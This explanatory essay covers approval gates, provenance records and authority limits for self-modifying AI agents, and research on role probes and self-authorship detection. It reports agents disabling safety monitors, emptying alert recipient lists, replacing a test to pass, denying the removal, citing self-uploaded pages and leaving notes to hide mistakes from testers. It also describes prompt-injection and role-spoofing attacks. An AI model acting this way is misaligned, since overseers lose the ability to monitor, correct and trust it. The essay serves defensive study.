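The provenance check catches errors that tests miss. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which failures that had never happened led to permanent new rules in 15 of 60 runs. Such a rule may do no visible harm in a test, but a gate that requires a log entry for the original failure would expose it.

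A reviewer needs to know where a cited source came from, as well as whether it exists. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that had to name large lakes and cite a web page. It found the right names but had no citation, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. A reviewer could have found this by comparing the page's creation time with the log of the agent's uploads.

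The more a bad change could affect, the stricter the gate should be. A misleading memory affects the tasks that retrieve it, while a faulty rule about when to stop testing may affect every task. Zhou and colleagues would therefore admit a fact about one repository fairly easily and recheck it at each use, but might require integration tests, unseen tasks and a rollback plan for a change to the agent's tools. The agent collects outdated and conflicting rules if the gate is too loose, and loses useful lessons if it is too strict.

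### Asking first or inspecting later

As of September 2026, coding products differ in whether the user must approve a change before it takes effect. Google's Gemini CLI extracts possible memories and skills (reusable instructions for a type of task) from past sessions, but never applies them without the user's approval. Anthropic's Claude Code writes memories about a repository by itself and lets the user inspect and edit them.

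The difference matters most when users ignore what the agent has proposed or saved. In Gemini CLI, the candidate "Payment calls need 90 seconds" has no effect if the user ignores it, but Claude Code can retrieve the same ignored memory in April and act on it.

Writing a memory before anyone approves it saves the user time. This is reasonable when a bad memory is easy to notice and fix, but not all bad memories are. According to Engadget, OpenAI found many instances during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model left instructions for its future versions on how to hide mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers. An approval step would at least have shown such notes to a person before they took effect.

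Asking the user first can also go wrong. If a user accepts 40 candidates without reading them, the system records 40 guesses as approved revisions, which is arguably worse than having 40 memories that everyone knows are unreviewed.

GitHub Copilot stores facts about a repository with citations to their sources, checks each fact against the current branch before relying on it, and retires entries that remain unused. This works well for a fact such as "the time limit is in the settings file", but it can't show that 90 seconds is a sensible limit, because the repository doesn't contain that information. Prime Intellect's Prime Agent keeps a history of changes to its prompts, skills and memory so that users can reverse them.

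A team can combine these methods. The shop could let the agent write its own notes about where files are, recheck them at each use, and require approval for anything that sets a limit, grants a permission or tells the agent how to deal with overseers.

Research systems rarely include a comparable human decision. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues classified, 99 used the results of running code to build or select updates, and 5 used human judgments such as code review.

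### Separating the proposer from the approver

An agent that approves its own changes can give itself any authority. Its approval also adds no information, because it already endorsed the change by proposing it. The agent may also repeat its own misunderstanding when it reviews the change, as it does when it writes its own tests.

Approvals under different names can come from the same approver. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider a candidate agent that gets approval from several certifiers that have different names but are all under its control. They call this self-certification, and their remedy is to judge independence by who controls each certifier. If the shop requires two approvals and the coding agent can start subagents that each cast a vote, the agent can meet the requirement alone.

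A subagent can still be a useful critic, but its approval shouldn't count as a separate one because it normally works under the main agent's direction. For the same reason, its objections need to reach someone the main agent can't overrule.

The evaluator also needs protection from the changes it judges. Gong and colleagues separate generating, selecting and committing a change, and warn that an evaluator that rewards finished tasks but overlooks permission violations may keep favouring unsafe changes. For example, an agent might finish a task faster by bypassing a permission check. If it can save the method as a skill and the evaluator measures only speed, the agent will bypass the check routinely.

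In a small shop, the maintainer who asked for a change may also be the only person who can approve it. This is acceptable for most changes, because the maintainer is still separate from the agent. For a change that affects customers' money, a second person's approval is worth the delay.

### The exact version and scope

An approval needs to identify its object precisely enough that software can check it. The table shows a record for the shop.

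| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Proposal 12, version 1, with its fingerprint |
| Applies to | The shop's code as of 9:38, with its fingerprint |
| Scope | Calls to the current payment service; no other calls |
| Approver | Name of the maintainer, and the rule that allows maintainers to set time limits |
| Material shown | Stored copy of what the maintainer saw |
| Time and expiry | Accepted at 9:40; review after 90 days |

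The version matters because an agent can keep editing after it asks for approval. If it changes the time limit from 90 to 120 at 9:41, the new file has a different fingerprint, and the software should request approval again. An approval that named only "the time limit proposal" would cover both numbers.

The record also has to name the code the change applies to. Suppose the shop tries each payment once when the maintainer accepts the 90-second limit, but a colleague raises this to three attempts just before the software applies the change. The approved line is the same, but the longest wait is now four and a half minutes instead of a minute and a half.

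In a busy project, changes are so frequent that a strict rule would keep cancelling approvals. It makes sense to ask for approval again only when a file that the proposal depends on has changed. This saves work but, like MATRIX, relies on a complete list of dependencies.

The approval should be kept in a store that the agent can read but not write to. An agent's memory of having permission is poor evidence, and Gong and colleagues cite a benchmark that links false memories of permission to unauthorised actions. The software should look up proposal 12 in the store before it applies the limit, whatever the agent remembers.

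### Copies, replacements and rollbacks

Two running copies of an agent's program have the same fingerprint, so Zhu and Wang give each running generation of an agent its own identity and its own share of authority.

In their main example, an agent may spend up to 100 units and occupy one place for a running program. It produces two modified versions, and both changes are harmless. If each version inherits the full permission, the pair can spend 200 units and run in two places at once, although every individual check was correct. The rule for copying is that the shares must fit within what remains:

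share(1) + … + share(n) ≤ granted − spent

If the original has already spent 40 units, its copies might receive 35 and 25, but they can't receive 60 each.

Splitting an agent's permissions between copies can also let them do something nobody approved. Suppose the shop's agent may read customer records for internal reports and send public notices to outsiders. If one copy keeps the right to read and the other keeps the right to send, together they could send customer records to outsiders. Zhu and Wang avoid this by authorising complete actions, including the data, destination and purpose, instead of separate permissions that copies can recombine.

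When a new version replaces an old one, the software has to shut out the old version and activate the new one in a single step. With two steps, a crash in between could leave both versions active. If the maintainers withdraw an agent's authority, the withdrawal must also apply to its descendants, including a copy that was offline at the time and returns with an old permission. That copy needs a new permission from a source outside the line of agents whose authority was withdrawn.

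A rollback restores an earlier version of a program but not the authority that version had. If the agent has used 40 of its 100 units and the maintainers return to yesterday's version, that version gets at most the remaining 60. The restored version also gets a new identity, even if every file is the same as yesterday's, so nobody can reuse an expired approval by reinstalling old code.

Zhu and Wang built a prototype and tested 32 decisions through two interfaces. All 64 results were as expected, with 28 permissions and 36 refusals. They repeated the decisions with a modified agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine. These tests and the paper's proofs show that the rules are consistent with each other, but not that a company could rely on the prototype, which doesn't verify who is making a request. The proofs also assume that every protected action passes through the checking software, which can't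 account for actions an agent takes by another route.

Zhou and colleagues point out that deleting a memory isn't enough to roll back a change if search indexes and saved configurations still depend on that memory. They cite research on skill collections in which deleting the original harmful skills recovered only part of the lost performance, because later skills had inherited the errors. It therefore helps to mark a suspect change as quarantined while the maintainers trace what came from it. Neither rollback nor quarantine reverses outside effects, such as orders that customers abandoned while they waited.

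### OpenAI's two incidents in October 2026

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI published a report about two of its agents that had weakened its misalignment monitoring, the software that checks for agents acting against people's intentions. Both agents were doing routine engineering work inside OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* identifies the report as a post on the company's Alignment Research Blog.

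#### The silenced alerts

On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to create evaluation tasks from employees' feedback in Slack, a workplace chat service. The researcher told it not to post in Slack while it searched. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that, 82 messages later, the agent applied this instruction to automatic alerts for the security team.

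Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes what happened in between. While working on a repair for the stalled monitor in the task software, the agent first decided that the instruction didn't cover safety alerts. Its subagent agreed and warned against silencing them, but the main agent then reversed its decision.

| Step | What the record showed | What a sound approval record would have shown | What it would not have prevented |
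|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher gives the instruction | No posting in Slack during the search | The same, with its scope: the agent's own posts, until the search ends | A misreading of the instruction |
| The main agent orders the subagent to suppress the alerts | Both agents had first wanted to keep them | No approval from the security team, and the subagent's warning | The change of mind |
| The subagent empties the recipient lists and makes suppression a condition for saving results | The edits, and findings that the monitor went on recording | A request to the security team, still unanswered | The edits, unless software blocks unapproved ones |
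| The agent reports to the researcher | Only that it had sent no messages | The unapproved edits, next to the agent's report | An incomplete report |

The researcher had told the agent not to post, and the agent treated this restriction as permission to change another team's alerts. A record with a separate field for authority would have made the missing approval obvious, because "do not post" doesn't approve any change.

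#### The removed monitor

On 6 October, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version without changing the user's existing tools. The user's program had a monitor, which the reference version lacked. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor, even temporarily.

| Step | What the record showed | What a sound approval record would have shown | What it would not have prevented |
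|---|---|---|---|
| Astra receives its instructions | Copy the reference code, keep the tools, never disable the monitor | The same, with the team that may grant an exception | The conflict between copying that code and keeping the monitor |
| Astra delegates the work to a subagent | Monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code | The original wording next to the looser one, with no approval for the change | A subagent that ignores the original wording |
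| The agents remove the monitor | Code without a monitor | A separate request for the removal, addressed to the responsible team | The removal, unless software blocks it; a careless approval |
| The agents replace the test that required the monitor | A test that required its absence | The old test, failing on the new code | An approver who checks only that the current tests pass |
| Astra reports to the user and answers a question | A completed job, then a denial | An entry for the removal, which the user could look up | The false answer |

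The change of wording in the second step is the easiest to prevent. Software could copy a prohibition word for word into every subagent's instructions, just as it can copy an origin label. A delegating agent could then add restrictions but not loosen the prohibition.

When the user asked whether Astra had removed the monitor, it replied, "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it," according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. OpenAI calls this false. The word "enabled" also leaves it unclear whether a disabled monitor had been there. Comparing the old and new code would have answered the user's question without Astra's help.

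Some news accounts are unclear about which monitor was involved. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that Astra removed its own monitor, but more detailed accounts describe a monitor in the program that Astra was changing. The distinction affects the remedy. Help Net Security reports several other cases in which OpenAI still monitored an agent but not the programs it had launched with monitoring turned off. Watching the agent more closely would help only if someone also checked those programs.

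#### OpenAI's response

Neither incident received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team, and the company's software did not automatically stop either run. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how, in March, OpenAI's internal monitor reviewed sessions after they had ended and sent suspicious ones to people. Such a review can uncover an unapproved change but can't block it until someone approves it.

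OpenAI requires an automated reviewer, Auto-Review, for all internal use of its coding agent Codex, and has now given it specific instructions to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, so the new instructions make an existing requirement more explicit. Whether they work depends on Auto-Review recognising such attempts, and some, such as emptying a list of recipients, don't look much like switching off a monitor.

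The company also plans to require a safety case for every category of work that its agents launch. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Each one would have to cover monitoring, and software would automatically stop any work that lacked an adequate safety case. This looks like the better measure because, like the "otherwise" line of the gate, it stops work that lacks approval even if no reviewer notices anything suspicious.

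According to SMARTmania, Codex monitoring runs in the service that handles requests to the model, where the agent can't reach it. Evaluation software is more exposed, partly because OpenAI did not require monitoring for weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna. Code without a monitor can therefore be legitimate, and an agent may copy it into a place where monitoring is required.

OpenAI doesn't know why the agents did this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes OpenAI's finding that both agents considered keeping the safeguards but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". The company is considering two explanations, which TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* quotes as "benign overpersistence or a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring in particular". An overpersistent agent would be too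 eager to finish a task and would push aside any obstacle, while an agent with the second tendency would be looking for excuses to avoid oversight.

To tell these apart, OpenAI plans to compare paired test cases, rerun the agents many times from the same point, and examine the models' activations. A paired test might give an agent two versions of a migration, one with a safety monitor in the way and one with an equally inconvenient performance logger. An agent that removes both equally often is probably overeager, but evasion is more likely if it mostly removes the monitor.

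In figures from September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks. These figures don't settle the matter, because Astra could still fail occasionally. Some of the drop in flags could also reflect missed cases, since OpenAI acknowledged at Astra's launch that its reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

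How much clearer instructions would help depends on the cause. An overeager agent may leave safety alerts alone if told explicitly that they are out of scope, but an agent looking for excuses would search that instruction for gaps. Software that refuses unapproved changes to a monitor helps in both cases, as long as the agent can't change that software too.

### Approval without attention

A signed approval can show who accepted which version of a change. It doesn't prove that they read it, and even a careful reader may have misunderstood it.

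A maintainer would need 50 hours to spend 15 minutes on each of 200 proposals. Signing them all in an hour leaves 18 seconds for each but produces the same approval record. If the maintainer carefully reads a random tenth and catches 80% of the faulty proposals in it, 92% of all the faulty ones still get through. It would be better to spend that time reading the proposals that could do serious damage, and to accept small, reversible changes automatically and label them as automatically accepted.

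The approver also needs the right material. An agent's own summary is a poor basis for a decision, because the agent chooses what to leave out. Astra's completion message omitted the monitor. Software outside the agent's control should instead show the approver:

- the actual difference between the old and new versions, with mere reformatting kept apart
- any test, alert, monitor or permission check that the change removes or weakens, at the top, however few lines it takes up
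- the effect on people, such as "longest wait for a stuck payment: 90 seconds before, four and a half minutes after"
- the origin of the idea, the number and the claim, and how the record obtained each label
- which cases now work and which have stopped working, since 12 gains and 9 losses would otherwise look like a small improvement
- objections from other agents or people
- the exact scope, the expiry date and the way to undo the change

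Even with all this on the screen, people can still approve a change without reading it carefully. For important changes, the software could ask the approver a question before it accepts the signature, such as how long a customer might now have to wait. A maintainer who answers "90 seconds" has overlooked the three attempts, and the answer reveals this before the change goes live. The question has to vary, or people will learn the expected answer. The software should also hide the stated effect until the approver has replied.

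The time an approver spends on a proposal is weaker evidence that they read it. Three seconds on a 300-line change strongly suggests that nobody read it, but an approver who took ten minutes may have been away from the screen.

A team can measure approvers' attention more directly by mixing in proposals it knows are faulty and using software to stop them from taking effect. If an approver rejects 12 of 20 over a month, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. Approvers should know that the team does this, but not which proposals are planted. The measured rate will be too high if the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones, so one planted proposal should be a large, tidy change in which a single line turns off an alert.

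## Reading from a model's activations whom it takes to be speaking

Labels, logs and approvals are outside the model. A log can correctly show that a sentence came from a web page while the model treats that sentence as a maintainer's instruction or as its own earlier conclusion. Ye and colleagues call this mistake role confusion and built a tool called a role probe to measure it.

### How a role probe works

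A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. At each layer, the model represents a token as a long list of numbers, h. The role probe has a set of weights for each of five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its visible answer, and tool output. It turns the weighted sums into probabilities:

P(role r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

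Here wᵣ · h is the weighted sum for role r, bᵣ is a constant, and the sum in the denominator runs over all five roles. The token's reasoning score is the probability for the reasoning role, which estimates how strongly the model represents the token as part of its own reasoning. The user and tool scores are defined the same way.

To train the probe, Ye and colleagues wrapped each of 250 passages of ordinary web text in each of the five role tags. The probe had to predict from the activations of a passage's tokens which tag surrounded them.

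Using the same passages for every role matters because the style of text in real conversations varies with the tag. Users ask questions, tools return data, and a model's reasoning has its own style. A probe trained on real conversations could get most answers right by recognising questions, and a high user score might then mean only that the text looked like a question. When the same passage appears in all five tags, the probe can't use its wording to identify the tag. Ye and colleagues also added filler text so that the probe couldn't use the passage's position. The probe can therefore learn only what the tag itself does to the activations.

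### Style outweighs the tag

Ye and colleagues first tried the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, while the user's messages scored 3% and the visible answers 5%. Without any tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The style of the passage produced the same internal signal as the tag, and when the two conflicted, the signal matched the style.

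This was one conversation, on a model that suits the method. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues report that every model they tested clearly separated user text from visible answers, but fewer separated reasoning as clearly. A broader test used 200 real conversations and four models. It put text in a user's style inside tool tags, as happens when a web page contains a command.

| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
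|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tag lowered the user scores a little. If the tag alone determined whom the model took to be speaking, the scores would have fallen to about zero.

The text's position also affects the score. On gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the input scored almost 100% as system text, while a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens later scored 5%.

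Cues other than style can also mislead a model. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) compares misleading content with false structure, meaning formatting that wrongly suggests where one message ends and another begins. False structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than false structure did.

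Models' behaviour gives further evidence that the tag supplied by software is weak. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, keeping the wording fixed while changing how each instruction arrived. In tasks that required choosing a tool or a file, the models followed an operator's policy less often when it came in the real system or developer message than when it came in a user message with a written label stating its source. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model, with and without extended reasoning.

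The models mentioned the conflict or hedged about it in at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, according to a keyword count. If the shop's agent has a policy of 90 seconds and a saved note that recommends 60, it will probably follow one without mentioning the other. The maintainers would need software that compares the two.

### When a suggestion becomes the model's own conclusion

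A model can mistake outside text that resembles its reasoning for its own. In tests with harmful requests, such text had an average reasoning score of 79% on gpt-oss-20b, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning. When Ye and colleagues reworded the text in ordinary language but kept the argument, its reasoning score fell to 29% and the share of successful manipulations fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%), so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. This makes sense if the model was acting on what it took to be a finished decision rather than weighing an outsider's claim.

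Suppose the shop's agent reads a web page and mistakes a passage for its own earlier conclusion that payment calls need 90 seconds. The log correctly records the page with the label "external suggestion", but the agent may declare in its proposal that it worked out the number itself. The declared label would then be false, even though the agent didn't intend to deceive anyone. A maintainer could still find the page through the log.

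A model can also make the opposite mistake, without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude models write text that sounds like a user's command and later treat it as a real instruction. An agent could approve its own change this way. The log would have no record of a user sending the message, so software that looks up approvals in a separate store would still refuse the change.

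Ye and colleagues tested commands hidden in web pages by varying the text that framed a single command, which told an agent to send a file of secrets to an outside server. They measured the command's user score before the agent responded. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest. The score still predicted whether the agent obeyed after they adjusted for the role the framing claimed.

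Most leading closed models now resist imitations of their reasoning, according to Ye and colleagues' write-up, but imitations of users remain a problem. Edelman and colleagues tested models on everyday tasks such as email and calendar management, using tool results containing text that imitated the content and structure of a user's message. The models carried out the attacker's task more than 95% of the time, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time. The test let attackers put any characters into a tool result, whereas some real tools would filter them.

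### Thermometer or lever

The rise from 2% to 70% is a correlation, so the user score might measure something the model acts on, or it might merely vary with the real cause. Mogford, a professional security tester, reproduced the direction of the main results on gpt-oss-20b and tried to determine which explanation was right for imitated reasoning.

The first method was steering, which adds numbers to the activations to shift them in a chosen direction while the text stays the same. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the reasoning score but not the model's behaviour. Mogford then steered along a direction designed to change compliance, and that also did very little, so the method was too weak to show whether the reasoning direction influences behaviour or only correlates with it.

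Mogford then replaced the activations for the imitated reasoning with those for the reworded version. The success rate of the manipulation fell from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size reduced it just as much. These tests used 16 questions. They don't settle the issue for imitated reasoning, and they provide little evidence about commands that pass for a user's.

Charles Ye, who posts as charlescye, replied that the paper claims role confusion itself causes the manipulation. Ye said the probe's directions are measurements downstream of the model's sense of role, and the paper never claimed they were the cause. In the web-page experiment, the command stayed the same and the measurement came before the response. Ye argues that anything that raised both the user score and the success rate would have to be the perceived role or a component of it.

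This argument depends heavily on the word "component". A framing might make a command look like something to obey without making the model represent the user as its author. A signal that a command should be obeyed would respond to role tags and predict compliance, so it would fit all of Ye's evidence. It would also explain why the attacks work, but the model's mistake would then be about the command's authority rather than who wrote it.

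Ye and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the model. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) placed the same command in messages that asked a model either to carry it out or to summarise it as a note. A probe distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of about 0.92 on two models, even when the link between quotation marks and role was reversed from training. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.) A classifier given only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51. Models can therefore represent the difference between an instruction and data, at least when the user's own words mark it.

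Being able to read a signal from a model's activations does not necessarily make it useful to edit that signal. When Yu and colleagues edited activations along this direction in a test with simulated Slack messages, attacks succeeded about as often as they had without the edit (34.6%). Editing along a direction computed from successful and failed attacks in the same setting lowered the rate to 21.2%.

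Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found a similar gap in conflicts between system and user messages. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, yet a probe on its activations predicted with 97% accuracy which side would win. Predictions based on the type of conflict and the style of the messages were 80% accurate. On four of the conflicts, steering along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised obedience to the system message only from 13% to 16%, while steering along a direction averaged from four separate probes raised it to 53%.

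### Probes as a second check on labels

A probe can be useful for checking labels even if it only measures whom the model takes to be speaking and doesn't influence it. The software that assembles the model's input has access to the true role of every token, so it can compare that role with the probe's reading. If the probe gives a passage from a web page a high user score, the software can stop the agent before it acts and show the passage to a maintainer.

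Edelman and colleagues built such a detector by training probes on artificial conversations made of random tokens, with no examples of attacks. On new tests, the probes separated harmless inputs from successful imitations almost perfectly, and they did better than probes trained directly on attacks when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless inputs. Asking the model who had sent a passage was slower and failed when the passage included instructions about how to answer.

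Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, got weaker results with an adapted version of Ye and colleagues' probe. The probe distinguished 2,000 attacks from 1,000 harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.71 on Qwen3.6 and 0.77 on Gemma 4. For attacks that succeeded, its AUROC was 0.82 on Qwen3.6 and 0.80 on Gemma 4. A method that measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's task did better on successful attacks, scoring 0.95 and 0.89.

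The two studies measured different things. Gupta and Tembey probed for text that the model represented as a system message, and their attacks included many kinds of manipulation. Edelman and colleagues tested only imitations of another role, and counted only those that worked at least once in eight runs. Their detector can't find an attack that involves no false role.

Even a good detector interrupts people with false alarms. If the shop's agent reads 2,000 harmless tool results a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means 20 interruptions.

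The roles these probes detect also don't match the origins in the shop's record. An error log and a web page both arrive as tool output, so a probe that correctly labels both "tool" can't separate experience from external suggestion.

Running a probe requires access to the model's activations. The shop could run one on an open-weight model on its own servers, but if it rents a model over the internet, it depends on the provider. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5. A probe must also be trained and tested separately for each model, and its results depend on which layer it reads. In Mogford's replication, one of the main scores was about 87% at one layer but 67% at the layer Ye and colleagues had used.

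### Making models represent the source more reliably

A model could in principle identify roles without error. Chat software marks the start of each message with special tokens that outside text can't contain, so the model only has to find the most recent of these tokens and read the role beside it. Edelman and colleagues show that a two-layer network could do this. But in ordinary training, style and formatting indicate the same role as the tokens, so a model that relies on style also identifies roles correctly.

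Training on misleading examples removes one shortcut but can leave another. Edelman and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3.5-27B to resist either misleading content or false structure. Each copy did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on. Training against false structure gave no protection against misleading content, and training against misleading content helped only slightly with a few kinds of false structure. The researchers saw a small artificial model switch from one shortcut to another. After training against misleading content, it used message boundaries but didn't distinguish real ones from fakes.

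Other researchers have changed the model's design. Some add a role signal to every token, which marks the source throughout a long web page, not only at its start. Others leave gaps in the position numbers between messages, or feed each role into the model as a separate stream. Edelman and colleagues report that these designs improved resistance to attacks, but that their developers did not test them against false message boundaries. Ye expects that the hard part will be getting models to use the role signal, and suspects that models learn to associate styles with roles in pre-training, before they see most role tags.

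Role probes could help evaluate such changes. If a new design works as intended, user-style text in a tool result should have a low user score even when the attack is unfamiliar. If the score stays high but the model refuses, the model has probably learned to recognise the attack without representing its source correctly.

This kind of refusal may have a drawback. Ye and colleagues think current models resist imitated reasoning mostly by distrusting their own reasoning. Their evidence is anecdotal, but if they are right, a model may act against conclusions it really reached, and overseers who read its reasoning will learn less about why it acted.

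## Asking a model whether it wrote something

A company that rents access to a model over the internet usually can't run a role probe, but it can ask the model whether it wrote something. Suppose the shop's coding agent resumes a saved session, and one of the earlier messages under its name reads, "The maintainers have approved 90 seconds for all outside calls." No maintainer remembers approving this. The agent may have written the sentence, a bug in the software that saves sessions may have moved it from another conversation, or someone with access to the files may have added it. Asking the agent looks like the quickest check, but even a truthful yes would show only that the agent chose the words, not where the idea came from.

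A *prefill* is text in the model's turn that the model did not write. Some providers let a developer write the first words of a reply, which the model then continues. A developer can also add a whole invented reply to the conversation history. Prefills are useful for testing self-recognition because researchers know who wrote every word.

### Inserted preferences

A model might reject an inserted message only because the message is harmful or out of character. To avoid this, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) used harmless choices such as tea or coffee. They asked each model 1,527 such questions in seven wordings and kept only those where it chose the same option every time. Eight models had enough stable preferences, from 346 for DeepSeek V3 to 673 for Gemini 3 Flash.

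The researchers then inserted text that argued for the other option, in one of three places:

- In the model's reasoning, they inserted a few sentences that leaned towards that option and broke off midway.
- At the start of its answer, they inserted about 25 words.
- In an earlier turn, they inserted a complete answer, after which the user asked for a final decision.

After continuing the text, each model had to say whether it had written everything attributed to it so far, answering "me" or "not me" at once, without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged about 35% of the passages inserted into its reasoning but only 9% of the invented earlier answers. Four of the eight models flagged almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 never disowned text it had written, while Gemini 3 Flash disowned 7.9% of its own text in the reasoning test.

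These rates depend heavily on how one asks. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. For invented earlier answers, its balanced accuracy rose from near 50% to about 70% when it could reason first or had a description of how prefills work. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of altered texts and the share of genuine texts that a model judges correctly, so guessing gives 50%. A plainer question that didn't mention prefills gave worse results than the standard question.

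Warning Opus 4.5 at the start that it might not have written some of the text attributed to it raised its detection rate by 24 to 28 percentage points. The warning also made its final decision more likely to move away from its own earlier answer in unaltered conversations, from 1% of them to 12%.

The method of insertion may account for some of the 95%. Outsiders can't insert text into a closed model's hidden reasoning, so the researchers put it in the visible reply, after a marker that opens a block of reasoning. Opus 4.5 rarely writes this marker when it answers a casual question. When it caught these insertions, it cited an odd structure, mostly the marker, in 97% of its explanations. For the other two kinds of insertion, it most often cited an unfamiliar voice.

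Another experiment supports the model's statement about voice. The researchers asked the tested model to write the text they would insert, then had other models reword it without changing the argument. The rewording multiplied the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag the text by 4.7. A message from another session of the same model would not differ in voice this way, so the fault in the shop's software could be especially hard for the agent to detect.

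### Noticing and going along

Wang and colleagues separately measured whether a model resisted an insertion by returning to its usual preference. Opus 4.5 often did one without the other.

| Where the text was inserted | Flagged it but went along with it | Resisted it but did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier answer | 4% | 28% |

Resistance depended on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference. Rewording the text in another model's style had almost no effect. In the shop, an agent that ignores the inserted approval and keeps the limit at 30 seconds may still claim to have written the message. Another agent may apply the new limit and then correctly deny writing the message. The maintainers therefore need to check the settings file whatever the agent answers.

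### Success, formatting and other false cues

Real work contains many cues that have little to do with authorship but may affect a model's answer, such as whether the work succeeded. When Wang and colleagues showed models records of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. An agent that denies making a faulty change may therefore be responding to the fault. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful attempts.

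Formatting also skewed the models' answers. The test software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the text wasn't its own, and removing them changed how often it said it hadn't written the messages. Opus 4.5 did well on programming records but was near chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

To remove such differences, the researchers gave 14 models the same conversations, with some of the assistant's turns replaced. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. But the original turns came from public collections of conversations, so this test measures whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't belong, which is easier to define than recognising its own work. When the researchers simply asked the models to continue the conversations, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on a replaced turn, and they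 rarely did.

### Entropy and surprisal

A model may process foreign text differently without mentioning it. Researchers can measure this from the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. *Surprisal* is how unexpected the token that came next was:

surprisal = −ln p(token | preceding text)

*Entropy* is how uncertain the model was before that token arrived. It equals the surprisal that the model should expect on average:

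entropy = −Σᵥ p(v | preceding text) ln p(v | preceding text)

The sum runs over every token v that could come next. With natural logarithms, both quantities are measured in nats. Suppose the agent has written "a limit of" and assigns a probability of 99% to "90" and 1% to "60". The entropy is 0.06 nats. If "90" comes next, its surprisal is 0.01 nats, but if someone inserts "60", its surprisal is 4.6 nats. If the two numbers were equally likely, the entropy and the surprisal of either number would all be 0.69 nats.

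G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of five models as they read answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect held in both directions for every pair of models, so it can't be just because one model writes more predictable text. Overall, they estimate that a model's entropy on its own text is a quarter to a third of its entropy on other text.

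The size of the effect depends on the model. Among models with about 2 billion weights, the gap was essentially zero, and at about 70 billion it was 0.1 to 0.4 nats. Post-training matters too. G. and Lindsey followed the 32-billion-weight model OLMo-3 through four stages:

| Stage | Entropy on its own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| After pre-training | No clear difference |
| After training on example answers | Lower, but only in the assistant's turn |
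| After training on preferred and rejected answers | Lower in the assistant's turn, the user's turn and plain text |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Lower still in all three |

Low entropy doesn't prove authorship, because a model's predictions also have low entropy on famous passages it has memorised. Part of the effect seems to come from a running measure of surprise inside the model. When the researchers steered activations towards patterns that normally follow a surprising token, the entropy of the next prediction rose.

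### A separate mechanism for the answer

When Llama-3.1-70B is asked whether it wrote something, its answer does not seem to draw on this internal signal. If it did, an overseer could treat the answer as a rough measure of the signal.

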